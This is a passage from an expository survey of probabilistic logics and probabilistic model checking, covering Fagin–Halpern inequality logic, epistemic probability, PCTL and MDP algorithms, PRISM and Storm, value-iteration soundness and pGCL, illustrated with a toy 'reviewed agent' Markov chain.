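1. Propositional reasoning: all tautologies, with the rule that from $f$ and "if $f$ then $g$" one may infer $g$.
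2. Reasoning about inequalities: every valid statement about linear inequalities, with probability terms in place of its variables. For example, if $P(A) \ge P(B)$ and $P(B) \ge P(C)$, then $P(A) \ge P(C)$.
3. Reasoning about probability: $P(\varphi) \ge 0$; $P(\text{true}) = 1$; $P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi) = P(\varphi)$; and $P(\varphi) = P(\psi)$ if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are logically equivalent.

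These are enough to derive the expert's bounds without a table. Since $p \wedge \neg q$ is equivalent to the negation of $p \to q$, its probability is 0.1. By additivity, $P(p \wedge q) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Additivity also gives $P(q) = P(p \wedge q) + P(\neg p \wedge q)$, and the last term is not negative, so $P(q) \ge 0.7$. The upper bound follows similarly, because $q$ implies $p \to q$.

Fagin and his colleagues proved that the system is complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived in it, by reducing the problem to systems of linear inequalities. Suppose a formula contains $n$ basic propositions. These give $2^n$ complete descriptions of a world, and the third group of axioms lets one replace each $P(\varphi)$ with the sum of the probabilities of the descriptions that make $\varphi$ true. Propositional reasoning then breaks the formula into alternative systems of linear inequalities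 with $2^n$ unknowns, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. If one of the systems has a solution, that solution is a model of the formula. If none does, a contradiction can be derived from the formula, because each step of an algorithm that looks for a solution can be reproduced as a derivation in the logic, as Pacuit and Sack explain in *Reasoning with Probabilities*. The negation of a valid formula has no model, so a contradiction can be derived from it, which proves the formula.

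Completeness here covers only single formulas and finite sets of premises. No distribution satisfies the infinite set $P(p) > 0$, $P(p) \le 1/2$, $P(p) \le 1/3$, $P(p) \le 1/4$ and so on, because $P(p)$ would have to be positive yet smaller than every fraction in the list. Every finite subset can be satisfied, however. A finite proof can use only finitely many premises, so no sound system of finite proofs can derive a contradiction from the full set.

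### Why the numbers cost so little

Satisfiability for this logic is NP-complete, which means that an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time and that every other problem with this property reduces to it. Satisfiability for propositional logic is already NP-complete, so adding probabilities moves the problem to no higher complexity class. This is surprising because the logic's completeness proof involves $2^n$ unknowns.

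*A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities*, which treats a closely related language, gives the argument in both directions. The problem is at least as hard as propositional satisfiability, because a propositional formula $\varphi$ is satisfiable exactly when the formula $P(\varphi) > 0$ is. For the other direction, it is enough to show that every satisfiable formula has a small model. This holds in the logic of Fagin and his colleagues because a system of $r$ linear equations that has a non-negative solution has one in which at most $r$ unknowns are positive. The expert's two probabilities and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 give three equations, and three sets of worlds are enough, with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the exponentially many worlds can therefore have weight 0, so an algorithm can guess the few worlds with positive weight, along with their weights, and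 check the result quickly. No known algorithm avoids an exponential search in the worst case, so Nilsson's problem of size remains.

Reasoning is harder when formulas can multiply probabilities. Independence, $P(A \wedge B) = P(A)P(B)$, requires a product, but comparing a conditional probability with a fixed number does not: if $P(B) > 0$, then $P(A \mid B) \ge 2/3$ means the same as $3P(A \wedge B) - 2P(B) \ge 0$. Specifications with products may have no model with rational weights. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are independent and equally probable, and $P(A \wedge B) = 1/2$, then each has probability $1/\sqrt{2}$. Fagin and his colleagues placed satisfiability for the language with products between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports that later work showed the problem to be exactly as hard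 as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

The 1988 paper also covers events that have no probability. Suppose a ball is drawn at random from a bag of 30 red balls and 70 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The general version of the logic assigns "blue" the largest defined probability of any event that guarantees blue, which here is 0. "Yellow" also gets 0, but "blue or yellow" gets 0.7, so additivity fails and weaker axioms replace it. The resulting functions are the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory, an approach to uncertain evidence that does not require a precise probability for every event. Satisfiability is again NP-complete.

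### Most birds and this bird

The formulas so far have had no variables for individuals. A logic with variables must distinguish "90 per cent of birds fly" from "this bird, Tweety, flies with probability 0.9". Halpern showed in 1990 that these similar-sounding statements need different semantics.

The statement that a randomly chosen bird flies with probability 0.9 is statistical. Its model is a single world with a probability distribution over the individuals in it. The formula is $P_x(\text{Flies}(x) \mid \text{Bird}(x)) = 0.9$, where the subscript means that $x$ is an individual drawn at random. The statement that Tweety flies with probability 0.9 concerns belief. Its model has a distribution over possible worlds, and $P(\text{Flies}(\text{Tweety})) = 0.9$ means that the worlds where Tweety flies have a total weight of 0.9.

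Neither semantics can easily express what the other expresses. In the statistical model, "Tweety flies" contains no variable for the random draw to affect, so it has the same truth value whichever individual is drawn, and its probability is 1 or 0. In the belief model, two ways of expressing the statistic fail. "With probability at least 0.9, all birds fly" is false for an agent who knows that some birds, such as penguins, cannot fly, because that agent gives "all birds fly" a probability of 0. "Every bird is such that it flies with probability at least 0.9" is false if the agent knows that a particular bird is a penguin.

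A combined model has both kinds of distribution. Suppose there are ten birds, including Tweety, and an agent is certain that exactly nine of them fly but has no idea which one doesn't. Her model has ten worlds of equal weight, and Tweety flies in nine of them, so her credence that Tweety flies is 0.9. If she learns that Tweety is a penguin, her credence falls to 0 while the statistic stays at 90 per cent. Even before she learns this, the axioms don't require her credence to match the statistic. A separate principle is needed for that, much as Lewis needed his Principal Principle to get from chance to credence.

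### What agents know about each other's probabilities

The logic of inequalities has one distribution, which belongs to nobody in particular. Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, gave each agent its own probabilities and added an operator for knowledge. Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, work with a simple version of the resulting models. An epistemic probability model has

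- a set $S$ of states,
- for each agent $i$, an equivalence relation $\sim_i$ that links the states $i$ can't tell apart,
- for each agent $i$ and state $s$, a probability distribution $P_i(s)$ over the states,
- a list of the basic propositions that are true in each state.

The formula $K_i\varphi$, "$i$ knows that $\varphi$", is true in $s$ if $\varphi$ is true in every state that $i$ can't distinguish from $s$. The formula $P_i(\varphi) = k$ is true in $s$ if the distribution $P_i(s)$ assigns total probability $k$ to the states where $\varphi$ is true. Both formulas have a truth value in each state, so either can occur inside the other.

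Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with her hand, while Bob watches without seeing how it landed. The model has two states, heads and tails. Ann can tell them apart and gives the actual one probability 1. Bob can't, and in either state he gives each of them 1/2. If the coin in fact shows heads, and $h$ stands for that fact, all of these are true:

$$K_{Ann}\big(P_{Bob}(h) = \tfrac12\big), \qquad P_{Bob}(K_{Ann}h) = \tfrac12, \qquad K_{Bob}\big(K_{Ann}h \vee K_{Ann}\neg h\big).$$

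Ann knows that Bob gives heads a probability of 0.5. Bob also gives a probability of 0.5 to the statement that Ann knows the coin shows heads, and he is certain that she knows whether it shows heads or tails. The earlier logic of inequalities cannot express any of these statements.

The definition doesn't specify how knowledge and probability are related. Van Benthem and his colleagues mention two natural conditions: an agent gives positive probability only to states compatible with what it knows, and it has the same distribution in states it can't tell apart. The second condition means that agents know their own probabilities, so $P_i(\varphi) = k$ implies $K_i(P_i(\varphi) = k)$. If actions take the place of agents, the same kind of model describes a machine, and $P_a(\varphi) = k$ means that $k$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to a state where $\varphi$ holds.

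### Who is on the other side of the bet?

The probability of heads for Bob's coin seems to be 1/2, but since the coin has already landed, one could equally say that it is 1 or 0 and Bob doesn't know which. Both answers fit the definition of a model. Bob's sample space, the set of states over which his distribution ranges, is {heads, tails} in both states for the first answer, while for the second it is {heads} if the coin shows heads and {tails} if it shows tails. Under the second answer, Bob doesn't know his own probability. In the heads state, $P_{Bob}(h) = 1$ is true but $K_{Bob}(P_{Bob}(h) = 1)$ is false, because he can't rule out tails.

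*Knowledge, probability, and adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) explained such disagreements through bets. Suppose Bob is willing to bet on heads at even odds. Against Carol, who hasn't seen the coin either, he breaks even on average, so 1/2 is the right probability for him to use. Ann has seen the coin and can take the bet only when it shows tails, in which case Bob loses every time. To protect himself against her, he should use the probability computed over the states that both he and Ann consider possible, which is 1 or 0. On this view, the right sample space depends on what the opponent knows, so "Bob knows that heads has probability at least 1/2" is a claim about which bets are safe and against whom.

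The opponent may also control when the bet takes place. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and Bob, who has no clock, can't tell how many tosses have happened. He bets that the latest toss landed heads. An opponent who sees the results can wait for the first tails and hold the bet then. Bob wins only if all ten tosses land heads, which has probability 1/1,024, even though each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads.

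### Choices that have no probability

Bob's coin had a known bias, but *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) considers a case in which Alice first chooses between a fair coin and a double-headed one, and nothing determines how likely she is to choose either. If she chose the fair coin with probability $r$, the next toss would land heads with probability $1 - r/2$, which can be any number from 1/2 to 1. Since there is no $r$, the probability of heads is not yet defined.

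Halpern and Tuttle divide the runs into two sets, one for each coin, and define a separate distribution on each. The probability of heads is 1/2 in the first set and 1 in the second, and an observer who doesn't know which coin Alice chose knows only that it is one or the other. Their "adversary" first fixes every choice like Alice's, as a scheduler does in an MDP, and only chance remains. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020), a study of probabilistic beliefs in distributed systems, follows the same order and traces the idea to Pnueli. Similarly, an auditor with no credence about whether the reviewed agent always proceeds or always rushes can know only that the probability of a breach is either 0.0125 or 0.05.

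A drawback of this caution is that the two-part answer does not reflect evidence about which coin Alice has. Suppose the first 100 tosses all land heads. The probability of heads on toss 101 is still 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed, even though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability $2^{-100}$. An observer with a prior credence for each coin could apply Bayes' rule, but the example provides no prior. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* therefore adds formulas for the weight that an observation lends to a hypothesis, which is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. For the double-headed coin this is $1/(1 + 2^{-100})$, very nearly 1. The weight measures only how strongly the tosses favour that coin. An observer who had excellent reason beforehand to think the coin fair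 could still combine the weight with her prior and reach a lower credence that the coin is double-headed.

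## Probabilistic temporal logic and model checking, from 1982

The first temporal logics for randomised programs, such as Lehmann and Shelah's of 1982, could express that a property holds with probability 1, but not that it holds with probability 0.9. For many randomised algorithms, designers cared about probability 1. If two processes need the same resource and both toss a coin until their results differ, one of them gets it with probability 1, although the results could match forever. Hart and Sharir used the same notion of correctness, and in 1985 Vardi applied it to concurrent programs, where a scheduler decides which process moves next. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) defines such a program as correct if its specification holds with probability 1 under every scheduler.

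In a finite Markov chain, whether a temporal property has probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The reviewed agent ends in "done" or "breach" with probability 1 whether its chance of a breach per attempt is 0.01 or 0.5. Checking whether a property has probability 1 is therefore useful when the exact transition probabilities are unknown, but it doesn't help with systems that may fail occasionally. The property "the agent never commits a breach" has probability below 1 even if the chance per attempt is one in a billion.

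Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson removed this restriction in PCTL, which allows any number from 0 to 1 as a probability bound. An engineer can use it to require, for example, that the agent finishes with probability at least 0.98. *Probabilistic Model Checking* lists the performance and reliability of computer networks among the original motivations.

### What a PCTL formula can express

PCTL has state formulas φ, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas ψ, which are true or false of a run:

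$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \neg\varphi \mid \mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi] \qquad\qquad \psi ::= \mathrm{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi \,\mathrm{U}\, \varphi \mid \varphi \,\mathrm{U}^{\le k}\, \varphi$$

Here $a$ is a label, $\bowtie$ stands for ≤, <, ≥ or >, and $p$ is a number from 0 to 1. The last path formula is an "until" with a deadline, so its second condition has to come true within $k$ steps. The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula:

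$$s \models \mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi] \quad\text{exactly if}\quad \Pr\nolimits_s(\psi) \bowtie p,$$

where $\Pr_s(\psi)$ is the probability that a run from $s$ satisfies $\psi$. As before, F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and a bound on "always" can be rewritten as a bound on "eventually".

Because $\mathrm{P}_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$ is itself a state formula, it can occur inside another. The formula

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.98}\big[\mathrm{X}\; \mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]\big]$$

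means that, with probability at least 0.98, the next step leads to a state from which the risk of a breach is at most 0.01. This is the kind of nested threshold that Kozen's PPDL lacked.

The bounds $>0$ and $\ge 1$ come close to "on some run" and "on every run" in CTL. $\mathrm{P}_{>0}[\mathrm{F}\,a]$ is true exactly when some run reaches $a$, since the finite path to $a$ has positive probability. But $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}[\mathrm{F}\,a]$ is weaker than "every run reaches $a$", as the two coin-tossing processes show. For "always $a$", the bound $\ge 1$ is equivalent to "on every run", because any run that violates "always $a$" does so after finitely many steps, and that finite path has positive probability.

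### The algorithm on the reviewed agent

The model checking algorithm works from the inside of a formula outwards. For each subformula, it finds all the states where that subformula is true, and then treats the result as a new label. For the nested formula above, the steps are:

| | working | check | done | breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of F breach | 5/401 ≈ 0.0125 | 1/401 ≈ 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |
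| $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]$ | false | true | true | false |
| probability that the next state satisfies it | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| whole formula | true | false | true | false |

The first row takes most of the work. The algorithm begins with a graph search that ignores the size of the probabilities. Searching backwards from "breach" finds "working" and "check" but not "done", so "done" gets the value 0. A second search finds the states from which a breach is certain, in this case only "breach" itself, and gives them the value 1. For the remaining states, the value is the weighted average of the values one step later:

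$$x_{\text{working}} = 0.01 + 0.99\, x_{\text{check}}, \qquad x_{\text{check}} = 0.2\, x_{\text{working}}.$$

These are the equations Kozen's calculus gave for the same chain. Their solution is $x_{\text{working}} = 0.01/0.802 = 5/401$, so in "working" a bound of 0.02 on the risk of a breach holds, but a bound of 0.01 fails.

Without the graph search, the equations would have more than one solution, because "done" leads only to itself and could take any value. The search also determines the values 0 and 1 without rounding errors. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that the search is the only step needed when every bound in the formula is 0 or 1.

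A deadline simplifies the calculation, because the algorithm averages only once for each step allowed. It starts with 1 for "breach" and 0 for the other states. After one round, "working" has the value 0.01. After two rounds, "check" has the value 0.002. After three rounds, "working" has the value $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.002 = 0.01198$, which is the probability of a breach within three steps.

The running time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the number of states. Satisfiability is much harder.

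### Best and worst schedulers

Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended PCTL to Markov decision processes (MDPs) in 1995. In an MDP, $\mathrm{P}_{\le p}[\psi]$ is true in a state if the probability of $\psi$ is at most $p$ under every scheduler, so the algorithm computes the maximum probability over all schedulers. For a lower bound, it computes the minimum.

If the reviewed agent may also rush, with a 0.05 chance of a breach, the equation for the maximum in "working" becomes

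$$x_{\text{working}} = \max(0.01 + 0.99\, x_{\text{check}},\; 0.05).$$

The solution is 0.05. With a minimum in place of the maximum, it is 5/401, about 0.0125. These are the two ends of the range found earlier by considering all schedulers. The algorithm doesn't need to consider them all, because for an "until" without a deadline, there is always an optimal scheduler that chooses the same action every time it is in the same state. Here there are only two schedulers of this kind.

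In an MDP, a probability bound and its opposite can both be false. In "working", $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]$ is false because the agent could rush, and $\mathrm{P}_{> 0.02}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]$ is false because the agent could always proceed. The negation of the first formula means only that under some scheduler the probability of a breach exceeds 0.02.

In *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (2018), Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues describe three ways to solve such equations. Linear programming runs in polynomial time and finds the smallest numbers that satisfy $x_{\text{working}} \ge 0.05$ and the other inequalities. Policy iteration starts from some scheduler, computes its values and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If it starts from "always proceed", it switches to "rush", and then no other action is better. Value iteration starts with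 0 in every undecided state and applies the equations repeatedly. They report that in practice linear programming doesn't scale to large models and the other two methods are faster.

A scheduler that chooses only actions that are optimal according to the equations may never reach the goal. Suppose the agent can also wait, which leaves it in "working", and we want the maximum probability of reaching "done". Waiting leads to a state with the same value, so it is among the best actions in the equation, but an agent that waits forever never finishes. A tool that outputs a scheduler must therefore check that each action it selects also makes progress towards the goal.

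### Automata for LTL

PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each probability bound. It therefore has no straightforward way to ask how likely the reviewer is to reject the agent's work at least once before the agent finishes. The LTL formula for this is

$$\mathrm{F}(\text{check} \wedge \mathrm{X}\ \text{working}) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{F}\ \text{done}.$$

Adding a probability bound around "X working" would make the formula describe states where a rejection is likely, rather than runs where one happens.

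The usual method translates the LTL formula into an automaton that reads the labels of a run and remembers what matters for the formula. For this example, it has to remember whether a rejection has already happened. The algorithm then builds a product, whose states pair a state of the chain with a state of the automaton. The probability of the formula is the probability of reaching "done" with a rejection in memory:

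$$0.99 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{396}{401} \approx 0.196.$$

No finite part of a run can show whether a property such as "the agent returns to working infinitely often" holds. A Rabin automaton can express such a property using a list of pairs of state sets $(L, K)$. It accepts a run if, for some pair, it visits $L$ only finitely often and $K$ infinitely often. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and visits every state in that set infinitely often. The algorithm checks which of these sets meet the acceptance condition, then computes the probability of reaching one that does. For an MDP, it looks for sets of states in which some scheduler can keep the run forever.

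The automaton must be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some series of guesses succeeds, but the right guess may depend on random choices the system has not yet made. Making the automaton deterministic can make its size doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined how much of this cost is unavoidable. For Markov chains, they remove the temporal operators from the formula one by one instead of building an automaton. To remove "F breach", for example, they replace the state "working" with two copies, one for runs that will end in a breach and one for runs that won't. The probabilities in each copy are conditional on that outcome. An agent that will end in a breach goes from "working" straight to "breach" with probability $0.01 / (5/401) = 0.802$. "F breach" is now a label, true in one copy and false in the other. This method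 decides whether a formula has probability 1 in time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is complete for polynomial space, as it is without probabilities.

For MDPs the problem is complete for doubly exponential time in the length of the specification, but the time grows only quadratically with the size of the program. This is often acceptable in practice, because programs tend to be large and specifications short. The best earlier upper bound was triply exponential. Vardi's 1985 paper contained a shortcut to a doubly exponential algorithm, but he later found an error in the shortcut.

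### Rewards

Probabilities don't cover questions about average cost, such as how many reviews an agent needs. For these, the modeller attaches a number to states or transitions, called a reward even when it measures a cost, and adds a formula $\mathrm{R}_{\bowtie r}[\cdot]$ that bounds its expected total. If each visit to "check" costs 1, the expected number of reviews $r$ before the agent reaches a final state satisfies

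$$r_{\text{working}} = 0.99\, r_{\text{check}}, \qquad r_{\text{check}} = 1 + 0.2\, r_{\text{working}},$$

which gives $r_{\text{working}} \approx 1.23$.

By definition, a run that never reaches the target has an infinite total. Since 1.25 per cent of runs end in "breach", the expected number of reviews before "done" is infinite. To get the figure of 1.23, an engineer has to ask for the expected total before "done or breach".

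In an MDP, keeping the number of reviews low may conflict with keeping the risk low. An agent that always rushes needs no reviews but has a 0.05 chance of a breach. Suppose we want as few reviews as possible with a risk of at most 0.03. A scheduler without randomness must proceed at least once, which requires 0.99 reviews on average. A scheduler that rushes at the start with probability 0.467 and otherwise always proceeds meets the limit with an average of 0.66 reviews. Multi-objective model checking searches for such compromises. The best scheduler may need to randomise, which is not necessary when optimising a single probability or reward.

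### Which states can be merged

In 1991 Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined when two states of a probabilistic system behave alike. For labelled Markov chains, a probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation such that any two related states $s$ and $t$ have the same labels and, for every equivalence class $C$,

$$\sum_{u \in C} \mathbf{P}(s,u) = \sum_{u \in C} \mathbf{P}(t,u).$$

Suppose the agent has two reviewers, each represented by a state. From "working", its work goes to the first with probability 0.5 and to the second with probability 0.49. Both reviewers accept with probability 0.8, and both their states have the label "check". These states are bisimilar because each moves to the class of "done" with probability 0.8 and to the class of "working" with probability 0.2. Merging them gives the original four-state chain.

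Every PCTL and LTL formula has the same probability in the merged chain as in the larger one, so the abstraction is exact. This is because every finite sequence of classes has the same probability from bisimilar states, and no formula can distinguish states within a class, because they have the same labels. Conversely, if two states in a finite chain are not bisimilar, some PCTL formula is true in one and false in the other. An algorithm can find the smallest equivalent chain by grouping states with the same labels and splitting each group until the states in it are bisimilar. Whether this saves time depends on how long the splitting takes. *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking*, a study cited in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026), reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

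Even a small difference in probabilities can make two states no longer bisimilar. If the second reviewer accepts with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.8}[\mathrm{X}\ \text{done}]$ is true only in the first reviewer's state. One can still merge the two states by giving the merged state a choice between 0.8 and 0.7. This turns the chain into an MDP whose minimum and maximum risks of a breach are 0.0125 and 0.0142. The true risk, about 0.0133, lies between them, and the maximum is low enough to show that the chain meets a limit of 0.02.

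If the original model is already an MDP, merging states mixes the scheduler's choices with choices that exist only because the abstraction has lost information. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe a method that gives the two kinds of choice to different players, which produces a lower and an upper bound on both the minimum and the maximum. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits some of the merged states and tries again. In one case study of a protocol that a network uses to recover from a faulty state, the abstraction reduced 1,048,575 states to 627.

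### Games between agents

The scheduler of an MDP makes every choice, so the analysis treats the agents in a system as either all allies or all opponents. A stochastic game assigns the choices to different players. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there.

The logic rPATL adds coalitions to PCTL. The formula $\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle \mathrm{P}_{\ge p}[\psi]$ means that the players in $C$ have a strategy that makes $\psi$ true with probability at least $p$, whatever the others do. Suppose the reviewer can choose at each review to accept with probability 0.8 or 0.5, while the agent can proceed or rush. Then $\langle\langle \text{agent} \rangle\rangle \mathrm{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]$ is true. If the agent always proceeds, the risk is highest when the reviewer always accepts with probability 0.5, because each rejection leads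 to another attempt. The risk is then $0.01 / (1 - 0.495) \approx 0.0198$. The same formula for the reviewer is false, because no reviewing policy stops the agent from rushing.

The equations now contain a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's, so the linear program for MDPs no longer applies, but value iteration still works. When players move at the same time, a good strategy may have to be random, as in a game where each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. *Probabilistic Model Checking* reports applications in security, where a network's attacker and defender have opposite goals.

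### PRISM and Storm

PRISM is one of the most widely used probabilistic model checkers. Its users describe a model as a list of commands, each with a condition and the possible changes with their probabilities. The reviewed agent takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0; // 0 working, 1 check, 2 done, 3 breach
  [] s=0 -> 0.99:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0);
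  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
```

Given the query `P=? [ F s=3 ]`, PRISM computes the probability of a breach instead of comparing it with a bound. PRISM also accepts MDPs, models with clocks, and continuous-time Markov chains, for which the specification language is CSL. Storm, a C++ tool designed with an emphasis on speed and memory use, accepts PRISM's modelling language and several others.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* sorted about 400 publications that apply PRISM, some of which reported results their authors had not expected. An analysis of NAND multiplexing, a technique for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, uncovered a flaw in an earlier analysis of the same design. In a study of bank PINs, the scheduler represented an attacker sending requests to the programming interface that handles the PINs, and the optimal scheduler was a working attack. Another project checked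 two designs for an airbag system against safety standards and identified the causes of the violations.

Model-checking results depend on the probabilities in the model. Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues stress that a formal modelling language doesn't help anyone choose these numbers. They suggest repeating the analysis with different values to find out which probabilities affect the results.

Ted Herman's self-stabilisation algorithm shows the use and limits of checking individual models. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations make the algorithm take longest on average. Probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture on the networks they tried, but each check covers only one network. The proof for all networks took more than ten years.

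### How the number of states limits them

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten copies of the reviewed agent running side by side have $4^{10}$ joint states, about a million, and twenty have more than $10^{12}$. Storing one 8-byte number for each of those $10^{12}$ states would take over 8 terabytes.

If the twenty agents are interchangeable and the specification refers only to how many are in each state, merging all joint states with the same counts leaves 1,771 states. This merging is a bisimulation. PRISM and Storm can also store a model as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which identical parts of the transition table appear only once. This helped with the Bluetooth protocol, where the analysts built several Markov chains with more than $10^{10}$ states each. The method works much better when the model is very regular. Other tools explore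 only the states that contribute most to the answer, or estimate the probability from sampled runs, which removes the memory problem but leaves a chance of error.

Speed comparisons between PRISM and Storm come mostly from Storm's developers. *A storm is Coming* (2017) reports that Storm's best engine was faster than PRISM's best on the overwhelming majority of tasks, sometimes by a factor of up to a thousand, although PRISM tended to be faster on large continuous-time chains. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm supported 96 of the 100 benchmark problems in QComp 2019, the first competition for such tools, while mcsta supported 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. On the 43 problems that all four supported, Storm and PRISM were very close with default settings, and Storm was clearly ahead when the developers could choose settings for each problem.

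### When value iteration stops too early

For a long time, value iteration, the usual algorithm in these tools, could return badly wrong answers. It approaches the true probabilities from below but may never reach them, so the tool needs a stopping rule. The standard rule was to stop when two successive rounds differed by less than a small threshold, often $10^{-6}$.

A small change between rounds doesn't mean that the values are close to the true ones. Suppose that at each step an agent finishes with probability $10^{-7}$, commits a breach with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise stays idle. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of a breach is 0.5. Value iteration in its simplest form starts at 0 and reaches $10^{-7}$ after one round. This change is smaller than $10^{-6}$, so the tool stops and reports $10^{-7}$. A rule that compares the change with the current value does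 better, but it still stops at about 0.083.

Wimmer and colleagues mentioned this danger in 2008, and Haddad and Monmege demonstrated it in 2014. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues ran an artificial example from Haddad and Monmege on existing tools. For an MDP with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5, the model checker MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

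Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, runs a second sequence that starts at 1 and approaches the true value from above. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the computation can stop when they are close enough. For the idle agent, narrowing the gap to $10^{-6}$ takes about 69 million rounds, so a correct answer can take much more computation than a wrong one.

The upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the reviewed agent can rush or wait, and we want its maximum probability of a breach. The upper value of "working" starts at 1, and waiting leads back to "working", so the maximum stays at 1 although the true answer is 0.05. To prevent this, a graph algorithm has to find the sets of states in which a scheduler can stay forever and merge each set into a single state before iteration starts. In a game, whether play stays in such a set depends on both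 players. *Value iteration for simple stochastic games* (Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues, 2022) gives a stopping criterion for that case.

Rewards raise a different problem, because an expected reward has no natural upper limit to start from. Baier, Klein and colleagues calculate an upper limit from how often a run can return to each state. They also save time by solving the model one component at a time.

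Two later methods need less work. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) safely approximates both probabilities and expected rewards. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests the guess with the same equations. If one round raises none of the guessed values, they are upper bounds on the true ones. For the idle agent, one round turns a guess of 0.51 into a slightly smaller number, so 0.51 is a valid upper bound. A guess of 0.49 goes up, so value iteration must continue. The method is not guaranteed to finish, but it did on every applicable model in the field's standard benchmark collection. It is also easy to add to an existing tool. In 2019, several tools still used the unsound rule by default.

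The organisers of QComp 2019 had to work around the problem. They accepted a relative error of up to $10^{-3}$, and a tool could have tuned its stopping rule to the known answers. The participants therefore agreed on a fixed setting of $10^{-6}$, but this put tools with sound and slower algorithms at a disadvantage. For the next edition, which Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues describe in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the organisers created separate tracks for different guarantees. Nine tools took part:

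| Guarantee | Tools in the track |
|---|---|
| exact fraction | Storm |
| exact except for floating-point rounding | mcsta, Storm |
| relative error always at most $10^{-6}$ | mcsta, PET, PRISM, Storm |
| relative error at most 0.05, with probability 0.95 | seven tools |
| relative error usually at most $10^{-3}$ | all nine |

Even the sound methods assume exact arithmetic. Computers round each result, and the errors can add up over millions of iterations. Using exact fractions avoids these errors but is usually much slower and limits the size of the models. Even so, Kohlen and colleagues (2025) put the unsound stopping rule first among several threats to the validity of probabilistic model checking that have emerged over the past decade.

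### The tools in 2025 and 2026

Several mature tools compute reachability probabilities and expected rewards on Markov chains and MDPs. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, which PRISM's developers co-wrote, names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset, which includes mcsta.

Support for harder problems is patchier. QComp 2023 covered these problems and did not rank the tools. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues describe 19 tools and conclude that support for LTL, stochastic games and MDPs with hidden states is still at an early stage. The comparison of tools for games used 16 benchmark problems, and the one for hidden states used only three. Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that most research papers come with a prototype that nobody develops into a stable tool.

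Some recent work makes it easier to combine tools. Volk and colleagues show how to extend Storm with short Python programs, so a researcher with a new algorithm doesn't have to write a model checker around it. *UMB* (2026) proposes a common binary format for Markov models. An earlier exchange format, JANI, let the organisers of QComp 2019 and 2020 give every tool the same problems.

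## Proofs about expected values, from 1996

Kozen's PPDL has no schedulers, because every choice in its programs has a probability. Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and Karen Seidel removed this limit in 1996. Their work led to the probabilistic Guarded Command Language (pGCL), which allows choices with and without probabilities. The program $\{C_1\}\,[p]\,\{C_2\}$ runs $C_1$ with probability $p$ and $C_2$ otherwise. The program $\{C_1\}\,\square\,\{C_2\}$ runs one of the two, with no probability attached. *Probabilistic Computations*, a chapter on the language, calls the second construct a reintroduction, because Dijkstra's original language had it and Kozen had replaced it.

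In Kozen's semantics, a program turns a start state into one probability distribution over final states. *An expectation-transformer model for probabilistic temporal logic* (Morgan and McIver, 1999) uses a model by He Jifeng in which a program yields a set of distributions, because a scheduler can settle the program's open choices in different ways. The weakest preexpectation of a function $f$ is the smallest expected value of $f$ over this set, so the expected value of $f$ is at least this large whatever the scheduler does.

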